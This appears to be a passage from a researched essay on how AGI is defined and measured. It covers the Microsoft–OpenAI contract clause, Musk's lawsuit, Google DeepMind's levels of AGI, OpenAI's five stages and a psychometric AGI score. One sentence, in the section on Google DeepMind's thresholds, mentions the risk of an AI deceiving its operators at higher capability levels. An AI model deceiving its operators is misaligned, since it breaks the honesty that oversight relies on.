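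The statement confirms that the contract contained a procedure as well as a definition, but doesn't give the definition. It could have been the charter's wording from 2019, the same wording with the $100 billion condition, or something new from October 2025. Press coverage didn't settle which. Fortune's report on the October deal had described AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a person or better. That is an easier standard than the charter's, which includes physical work and requires the machine to outperform people. The companies said the definition hadn't changed, but outsiders had no text with which to check this.

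Two months later the clause was apparently gone. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) published amended terms that do not mention AGI, and Microsoft posted the same text. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

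*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a cap the companies did not disclose. At that rate, if OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, it would have owed Microsoft another $10 billion for each year before the panel verified AGI. Under the new terms, OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early. In return, it got a cap on them and an immediate end to exclusivity, without having to wait for AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but no longer risked losing the payments if AGI was declared.

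Willison concluded, "as far as I can tell", that the AGI clause was dead. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, and the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new terms the same way. This seems right for the payments, since "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" is hard to read any other way. There is less evidence that the clause no longer applies to the research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's right to see them depended partly on the panel, and the April announcement mentions neither the methods nor the panel. That right could still be subject to an AGI condition, although under the October terms it would expire after 2030 anyway.

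The companies had replaced AGI with two dates and a sum of money in the terms for payments and the main licence. Those terms can be applied without judging whether a system is intelligent. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI, nothing in the published terms made its payments to Microsoft depend on whether that was true.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

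While the clause was in force, Elon Musk asked a court to apply it. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. Among other claims, Musk (2024) alleged in *Complaint* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, "is an AGI algorithm". He argued that it was therefore outside the licence Microsoft had obtained in September 2020, which he said covered only pre-AGI technology.

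He argued that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average human. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and had scored 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

This evidence fits the contract's definition badly. Passing an exam is not paid work, and the scores don't show whether GPT-4 could work autonomously. An incomplete version of AGI is arguably not AGI. When Musk sued again, he added a newer model, GPT-4o, which later won only 12.5% of its comparisons with professionals on OpenAI's GDPval test. His allegation looks stronger if AGI is defined by the range of things a model can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had used that standard to call the language models of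 2023 AGI, independently of any lawsuit.

Musk's second difficulty, described in his own complaint, was that OpenAI's board had to determine when the company had attained AGI, and it had not done so. A court might have stopped there, so Musk argued in advance that the board was no longer fit to decide. The directors had fired Altman in November 2023, he had returned within days, and most of them had then resigned. Musk alleged "on information and belief", which is weaker than proof, that Altman picked the new members with Microsoft's blessing and that they were "ill equipped by design" to make an independent determination. But the arrangement did have the flaw he described, because the contract relied on the judgement of a board whose members could change in a week.

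Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk refiled it in federal court that August, this time asking the court to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation models "constitute AGI" and lie outside Microsoft's licence. The defendants denied this, according to the text in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This description omits the OpenAI charter's references to autonomy and economically valuable work, so read literally it would include a chess program.

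The court never had to choose a definition of AGI. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his suit, and they did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). No court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4, or any other model, was AGI.

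Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported, but an appeal would first have to overcome the missed deadline. Even a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would now have little effect on the licence, because since October 2025 Microsoft's rights have covered models built after AGI.

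## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and other staged scales

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems by how well they do tasks and how wide a range of tasks they can do. The scale was meant to make it less important to decide whether a system is AGI. Musk's lawsuit, filed almost four months later, needed a yes-or-no answer to that question for GPT-4.

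### Six principles and two axes

"Levels of AGI" compares existing definitions of AGI and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not be conscious or think like a person. It should measure generality and performance separately. It should cover cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ability. A system should count if it has the ability, even if nobody uses it, because laws or public opinion can prevent its use. Tests should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble tasks people value in real life. And the definition should describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

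The resulting scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. The authors placed systems of the time in a grid:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
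| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2 (images) | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
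| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | none |

A general system's level is the minimum it must reach on most cognitive tasks, so it can be much better at some. "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Its overall rating was therefore "Emerging AGI".

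Autonomy has a separate scale. A person does everything at Level 0. Above that, AI can be a tool (the person stays in full control, as with a grammar checker), a consultant (it does something substantial, such as summarising documents, but only when asked), a collaborator (an equal partner), an expert (it leads, and people guide it or do subtasks) or an agent (it is fully autonomous). Morris and colleagues thought an agent would probably require Virtuoso AGI or better. They also stressed that a system need not run at the highest autonomy it could handle, since people may want more control for safety, teaching or enjoyment.

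OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. If a system outperformed 99% of professionals at every cognitive task but waited for instructions before each step, it would be Virtuoso AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, though it might not be AGI under the charter.

### What the levels leave open

Morris and colleagues list three questions that anyone designing a test for AGI would have to answer, but they do not propose a test themselves. The questions are which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. The last question matters to anyone who agrees with Voss that general intelligence is the ability to learn, because without a compulsory learning task, a system that can't learn anything new could still reach a high level using what it already knows.

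The share of tasks a system must pass can change its rating by two levels. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and at the 40th percentile on the rest. If it must pass "most" tasks, and "most" means more than half, it is Expert. If it must pass more than 60% of tasks, it is only Emerging, because the 40th percentile falls short of Competent. No required share makes it Competent, but averaging the percentiles would, since 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 40 = 73.

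The authors don't settle which rule to use. They write that a system can be assumed to have a given level if it passes the majority of the test at that level, but also that finding "several" tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that it lacks the level. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a system that passed 900 could meet both conditions. In a footnote they add that the required share will probably be very high but below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. That favours "Emerging" for the system in the example, though they call the exact share an open research question.

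The task list would also keep changing. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so the authors want a "living benchmark" to which testers add new tasks. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test, but a system's level can then change when the system hasn't. If the system in the example is strong on 600 of 1,000 tasks and testers add 250 on which it is weak, its share of strong tasks falls from 60% to 48%, and under the more-than-half rule it drops from Expert to Emerging. Anyone claiming a level would have to say which edition of the test they mean.

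A percentile also needs a reference group, and here the group changes with the task. The paper would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible, because most adults can't do most specialised tasks at all, and beating them would mean little. But someone has to decide who counts as skilled. Suppose one adult in ten can read an X-ray, and a system does it as well as someone at the 40th percentile of that group. It outperforms the 90% of adults who lack the skill and 40% of the remaining 10%, which puts it at the 94th percentile of all adults. The system would therefore be rated Emerging if compared with adults who can read X-rays, but Expert if compared with all adults.

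The ratings in "Levels of AGI" seem to switch between comparison groups. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". But the Expert level requires it to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing. The paper adds that in practice DALL-E 2 may be only Competent, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best out of it. DALL-E 2's level therefore also depends on whether an expert or an ordinary user tests it. The paper also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If they may, the standard rises whenever the tools improve.

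Scientific American raised several of these objections in its article on AGI. Morris told the magazine that people appreciate the levels as "a very practical, empirical definition", but that choosing the right tasks is still an active area of research. The levels are a practical vocabulary, but they won't be empirical until there is a test to go with them. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the levels as a first step and proposes measuring separate cognitive faculties.

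Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. It scores a system on each family by its worst result in that family, and awards a level only if every family passes a threshold. A system that is very strong in some areas and weak in others would get the level of its weakest family. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for its levels. An "agentic" language model, for example, must handle at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly.

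These rules remove some of the guesswork, but both scales define AGI differently from Morris and colleagues by requiring a system to improve itself. A machine that outperformed every professional but never improved would be superhuman on Google DeepMind's scale and fall short of AGI on these two. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* also allows each field to tighten its thresholds over time, so the scale's numbers could also change.

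Researchers have changed the categories too. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts "broad" AI between narrow and general, and places large language models between broad and general. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), which builds on the six principles, uses only three levels. The lowest, "Embryonic AGI", covers the best systems of 2024, and the highest is for systems that, given a vague goal, can develop themselves without human help.

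### Which level Google DeepMind calls AGI

Google DeepMind has renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its 99th-percentile threshold. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the new name in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's research plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, because they think it fits better. The change is harmless as long as readers know that both names refer to the same level.

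The company's choice of level has varied more. Shah and colleagues take Exceptional AGI (Level 4) as their reference point, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They acknowledge that different dangers appear at different capabilities and that the level is only an illustration. It is a reasonable choice for a safety plan, since Morris and colleagues had expected Expert AGI to bring mass job losses but thought that many extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators, would most likely emerge at Level 4 and above.

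Fourteen months later, another Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), used a much lower threshold. It uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and says that this is what the levels paper calls "Competent AGI". But Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult, whereas the report describes its standard as roughly the median individual performance of today's humans. The median human can't write a working computer program, so the two thresholds are far apart for programming.

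Genewein and colleagues also suggest that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of artificial superintelligence (ASI), somewhere between their AGI and full ASI. A 99th-percentile system, the reference point for AGI in April 2025, therefore counted as more than AGI by June 2026. The bar for full ASI also rose. In the 2023 levels, ASI had to outperform every individual human, but in the 2026 report it has to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues chose a fixed year because otherwise the experts might build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

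The three papers define AGI differently even though Shane Legg and his Google DeepMind colleague Allan Dafoe are authors of all three. Legg proposed the term AGI to Goertzel and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist.

Legg uses another set of terms in his public forecasts. In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he expected AGI around 2028. By late 2025 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

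Legg kept the year in his forecast but added the word "minimal". He may only have been clarifying what he had always meant, and the longer label is clearer. But someone who remembers only "AGI by 2028" could easily expect the symphonies by then. On 16 September 2026 he told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved and that he was still comfortable with his forecast for minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

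In a January 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. One of his tests was whether a machine could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. This standard is close to Legg's full AGI and far above his minimal AGI. CNA reported in September 2026 that the company defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds like Hassabis's standard, but it doesn't specify which people's abilities the system must match.

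Google DeepMind now uses several thresholds for AGI. A machine that could do the everyday cognitive work of most people but could never produce a new theory would be minimal AGI to Legg and probably AGI to Genewein and colleagues. It would not meet Hassabis's standard or reach the level in the safety plan. Some of these differences are reasonable, because a safety plan should prepare for systems stronger than the first ones to qualify, while a report on what comes after AGI needs a starting point. But people may mistakenly combine a date from one source with a definition from another. For example, combining Legg's 2028 date with Hassabis's general relativity test would produce a forecast that neither of them gave.

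### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI presented a different kind of scale to its employees in July 2024. As described by Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, who was following up a Bloomberg report, it runs as follows:

1. chatbots, which hold conversations
2. reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools
3. agents, which take actions
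4. innovators, which help with invention
5. organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives told employees that OpenAI was at the first stage and close to the second.

These stages differ in what the AI does, whereas Google DeepMind's levels differ in how well it does it. An agent that books the wrong flight half the time has arguably reached stage 3, while a reasoner that can solve problems no mathematician can solve, but only answers questions, is still at stage 2. Only the description of reasoners compares the system with people, and the others include no performance threshold. AI that could do the work of a two-person translation agency might be far from able to do the work of a car manufacturer, though both are organisations.

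A system also doesn't have to pass through OpenAI's stages in order. AlphaFold has helped scientists make discoveries, which fits the description of an innovator, but it cannot hold a conversation. The sequence makes more sense as a product roadmap, in which each stage is something OpenAI could sell after the previous one. It also mixes capability with autonomy, which Morris and colleagues keep separate, since moving from reasoner to agent is mainly a gain in autonomy. "Agent" is the middle stage on OpenAI's scale but the top level on Google DeepMind's autonomy scale.

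Employees can see from OpenAI's roadmap what the company plans to build next, and most people could tell a chatbot from an agent without running a test. But Goldman pointed out that the five stages don't mention AGI. OpenAI might declare AGI at stage 5, at stage 4 if an AI helped to cure cancer, or at a later stage not yet listed. She suspected that the ambiguity might be deliberate, because at the time OpenAI's board could end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding that AGI had arrived.

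### Progress without a finish line

The best reason to use levels is that people who disagree on the definition of AGI can still agree on a system's strengths and weaknesses. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers list a model's level at each kind of task in its documentation. A developer might report that a model was Expert at coding, Competent at legal research and Emerging at planning a long project. An employer or regulator would learn far more from this than from a claim about whether the model was AGI. Governments could also prepare for the risks of each level as it approached, instead of waiting for a single announcement of AGI.

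However, levels don't stop anyone from announcing AGI, and they give a speaker more ways to justify the claim. Every general level from 1 to 4 has "AGI" in its name. Google DeepMind classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" in 2023, so a company with a similar chatbot could have cited that rating to claim it had built AGI. A critic who counted only Virtuoso AGI could have cited the same table to say AGI was three levels away. Careful authors also choose different levels. METR's expert-level threshold falls between the level chosen by Genewein and colleagues and the one chosen by Shah and colleagues.

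This objection is mostly about how people use the levels. Speakers could answer it by naming the level they mean, but they often don't. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that when Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. "Our model is Competent AGI" would have been a better claim, because a critic could at least ask for the percentiles. To check it, the critic would still need the task list, the required share of tasks and the reference group, which the levels do not specify.

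## Defining AGI by tests of human cognitive abilities

Google DeepMind's levels lack a task list, but psychologists already have one for people. They have tested mental abilities for over a century and use a common scheme to sort the results. In October 2025 a group of 33 researchers turned that scheme into a definition of AGI, with named tests, pass marks and a score out of 100.

### How psychologists sort human abilities

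The scheme is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. It starts from the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, but that scores on some tests are more strongly correlated than scores on others. For example, someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows many facts, but is only somewhat more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head.

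Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that would produce such a pattern. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates at 0.9 with an ability called verbal knowledge, and a quiz correlates with it at 0.8 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). If the two tests have nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose also that a shape-rotation test correlates at 0.8 with visual ability, which correlates at 0.5 with verbal knowledge. Vocabulary and shape rotation should then correlate at only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Psychologists work backward from the observed correlations to the abilities that would explain them.

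CHC theory arranges cognitive abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as reasoning, and the top level is general intelligence, or *g*, which accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities. The number of broad abilities depends on the version of the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement. Most major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory, though some psychologists dispute the theory.

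Factor analysis can detect an ability only if people differ in it. If every adult had the ability to the same degree, scores on it would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". McGrew co-wrote the paper, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic. People with such opposing views of AI rarely sign the same definition.

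This definition compares the machine with one well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of all experts, and leaves out physical skills. A system could therefore meet this definition but not the one in OpenAI's charter, since a well-educated adult may know nothing about tax law or nursing.

The score covers ten broad abilities, mostly taken from CHC theory. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

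| Ability | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | get top marks in college-level exams; recognise a famous song | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems from basic arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
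| Working memory | reverse a list; answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spot what is missing from a picture; rotate a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech in a noisy room; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
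| Speed | read, write, calculate and react as fast as a person | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability splits into narrower ones worth a few points each, usually with a pass mark. For example, the pattern puzzles come in two formats, pictures and verbal descriptions. In each format, a system gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one if it does better, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile.

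The pass marks are much stricter for some abilities than for others. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five tests, one of which is about reading clocks. A system that scored 95% on four of them and 79% on the clock test would get neither point. In science, a system gets full marks if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology.

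The standard for a "well-educated adult" also varies from test to test. For speed, it is the average well-educated adult. For science and history, it is the top mark in Advanced Placement exams, which US high-school students take for college credit. That mark puts a student at roughly the 80th percentile or better among test-takers. One point requires making a short video, which nobody can do by thought alone. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but include the task because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images an important part of general intelligence. They say 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. Most graduates would presumably score lower, but the paper gives totals for only two models and no people.

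GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 19 of those points coming from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It still scored zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

Many articles give GPT-5's total as 58%, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. In that version, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 five points for working memory in the summary table but four in the detailed one. They later fixed this addition error, which lowered the total to 57%. They also changed the description of general knowledge from what is familiar to "most members of society" to what is familiar to "most well-educated people". The new wording implies a higher standard, but both models kept the same scores for knowledge.

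On 19 August 2026, the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Several generations of models had come out since GPT-5, so its 57% is a poor guide to what AI could do by then. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Checking that forecast would require running the tests on the newest models.

### What the total hides

Because the total is a sum, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

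Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. He uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, when p is −1. Fourati's "coherence" score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The table shows his results for the two models and adds the invented system for comparison.

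| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (using the earlier total) | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | about 38% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should also be zero, since it has no points for memory storage. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of a millionth of full marks, so that the formula does not break down. With a floor of a thousandth, GPT-5 would have scored 31%. (The 38% in the last row uses Fourati's floor, which would also lift that system's geometric mean from 0% to 25%.) The 16% therefore reflects the choice of floor more than GPT-5's abilities. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice, because it covers a range in which the geometric mean is only one point.

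Fourati's reason for being strict is that abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason, for example, and in many engineered systems the weakest part limits the whole. This seems right, and it also explains why a simple average works better for people than for machines. Human abilities are correlated to some extent, so hardly anyone would get full marks in nine of them and zero in the tenth. Machines can be much more uneven, with very high ability in some areas and very low ability in others.

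His other argument is weaker because it compares percentages from different tests, which have no common unit. He points out that the coherence scores are close to the models' results on two hard reasoning tests. GPT-4, for instance, has a coherence score of 7% and got about 6% on one of those tests. If that test had been a little easier, the same model would have scored higher on it and the two numbers would no longer match.

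Equal weights raise a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. But equal weights give more weight to an ability if the list splits it into several. McGrew's list of 16 has one ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, whereas the AGI score has two. If the two counted as one, GPT-5 would score 61%. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted as one ability because people learn them all at school, it would score 47%.

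The choice of average or weights doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because a system must score 100%, which requires full marks in every ability. The result depends instead on which abilities are listed and where the pass marks are set. The average does affect statements such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI", which deserve suspicion.

A threshold of 100% also requires a system to pass every item, so one that could do everything except judge which of two notes is higher would not count as AGI. A well-educated adult who was born deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing but clearly has general intelligence. A perfect score may be good evidence of AGI, but it doesn't seem necessary for it.

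### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists found the CHC abilities by studying how people differ from one another. A test that measures one of these abilities in people may measure something else in a machine, or nothing of interest.

One of the working-memory tasks is to put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person who hears the list has to hold it in mind while sorting it, so the result shows how much they can hold. A language model still has the whole list in its input while it writes the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this doesn't show that they have anything like a person's working memory. Knowledge tests have the same problem, because top marks in chemistry show that a student can learn a difficult subject from a few books and lessons, but show much less about the learning ability of a model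 trained on a large part of the internet.

Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, have a formal condition for comparing two groups on the same test. Members of both groups with the same underlying ability must get the same score on average:

E(score | ability, group) = E(score | ability)

A given score means the same thing in two groups only if a condition called measurement invariance holds. Researchers check this between groups of people, such as speakers of different languages, by comparing how the test items correlate within each group. They cannot do this for GPT-5, because they cannot calculate correlations from one system's scores. They would need scores from a large and varied population of AI systems.

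Such populations now exist, but the results are hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found strong correlations between AI systems' capabilities and the computing power used in pre-training. Larger models therefore tend to do better at many things at once, which looks rather like *g*. But they may do better simply because their developers spent more money on them, which would not show that their abilities divide up in the same way as people's.

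GPT-5's scores suggest that cognitive abilities are not correlated in AI systems the way they are in people. It got full marks in mathematics, including competition problems and university-level probability, but zero for visual reasoning. That combination would be very unusual in a person.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to the research on testing people, even though psychometricians have had a definition of general intelligence all along. An exception is *AI Evaluation* (2014), which considered using CHC theory to test AI, 11 years before Hendrycks and colleagues did. It defined a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, and it identified the drawback of testing for abilities instead of tasks: "we no longer have a clear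 definition of the task(s)." A tester has to pick a few tasks to stand for each ability, and the correlations between people's scores on different tasks justify that choice only when the test is for people, so a test for machines needs another justification.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They write that tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict how people will do on other tests, but that this "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". So they give reasoning no more weight than anything else, and treat the pattern puzzles as a direct measure of finding patterns, not as a sign of overall intelligence.

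On this view the score is a checklist. A system that can recall a story two days later has that ability, however it does it, and CHC theory just helps to avoid leaving out anything important. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the theory attractive. The paper calls CHC theory "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence", and that validation is for humans. Many of the tasks also matter little in themselves. One working-memory test involves noticing when a sound matches the one from two steps earlier, which hardly anyone needs to do. Psychologists use it because people who do well on it tend to do well at other things. If that link does not hold for machines, passing the test shows only that a machine can match sounds.

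### Memory aids and leaked questions

The zero for long-term memory depends partly on what the tester allows. In these tests, an AI might read a 3,000-word story, go through "48 hours' worth of experiences", and then answer questions about the plot. The tester has to start a new session, so the story is no longer in the model's input, and turn off external tools such as internet search.

Developers can work around a model's missing memory by putting weeks of earlier conversation into a very long input or by letting the model search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of context. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that retrieving facts from documents is no substitute for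 learning from experience.

But people use notebooks and calendars, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. Morris and colleagues, in proposing Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, wanted a definition to concern what a system can do and not how it does it. By that standard, a system that answers every question about the story correctly has remembered it, even if it looked at its notes. The objection that workarounds fail over longer periods is testable, and it is better than the objection that they are not real memory. A tester could leave the notes on, let the system accumulate a year's worth of experiences instead of two days' worth, and see whether it still passes.

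The rule about tools could change GPT-5's score by up to 14 points. If a tester allowed stored notes and GPT-5 used them to earn full marks for memory storage, its total would rise from 57% to 67%. If the tester also allowed internet search in the test for invented facts, and GPT-5 then passed, its total would reach 71%. Hendrycks and colleagues already allow search in one part of the test, the questions about current affairs.

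Another problem is that a model may have seen the questions before, because many of the tests in the definition are public and their questions and answers can end up in training data. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that researchers have documented such contamination across widely used tests. They add that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

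Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their definition consists of tasks, not datasets. They say a high score on a public dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient, and that testers should rephrase the questions or write similar ones to check whether the model has memorised the answers. This makes the definition harder to cheat and likely to last longer than any single benchmark, but it also relies more on the tester's judgment, because the definition doesn't specify how large a drop in score is acceptable. For example, one pass mark for arithmetic is 95% on a public set of word problems. If a model gets 97% on the original questions and 93% on a rephrased set, one tester may conclude that it had memorised some answers and fail it, while another may decide that the new questions were a little harder and pass it.

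### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a different list, which also divides general intelligence into ten parts, called cognitive faculties (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers include Morris and Legg, who also worked on the levels paper. Their list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology, so it does not depend only on differences between people's test scores.

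Enterprise DNA (2026) lists the ten abilities as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem-solving and social cognition. The last two are composites that draw on the other eight. Google's announcement, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, defines generation as producing outputs such as text, speech and actions, and learning as acquiring new knowledge through experience and instruction.

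Both lists include memory, reasoning, and some form of seeing and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat knowledge, literacy and mathematics as separate abilities, and GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from these three. Google DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for any of them, but it does have one for learning and one for social skills. Hendrycks and colleagues test learning mainly through memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, and spread social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning. A model with GPT-5's strengths would therefore probably look less advanced on Google DeepMind's list, even though its abilities would be the same.

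The human baselines differ too. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly take their pass marks from published human results or set them by judgement. Google DeepMind's researchers want to give people and machines the same tasks. According to the passage that *On Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) quotes, testing would have three stages:

1. Test the AI on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers have not seen.
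2. Give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults.
3. Find where the AI falls in the range of human results for each faculty.

This is an improvement because it measures what people can do instead of assuming it. Keeping the questions secret also helps prevent contamination, though outsiders would then have to trust whoever holds them.

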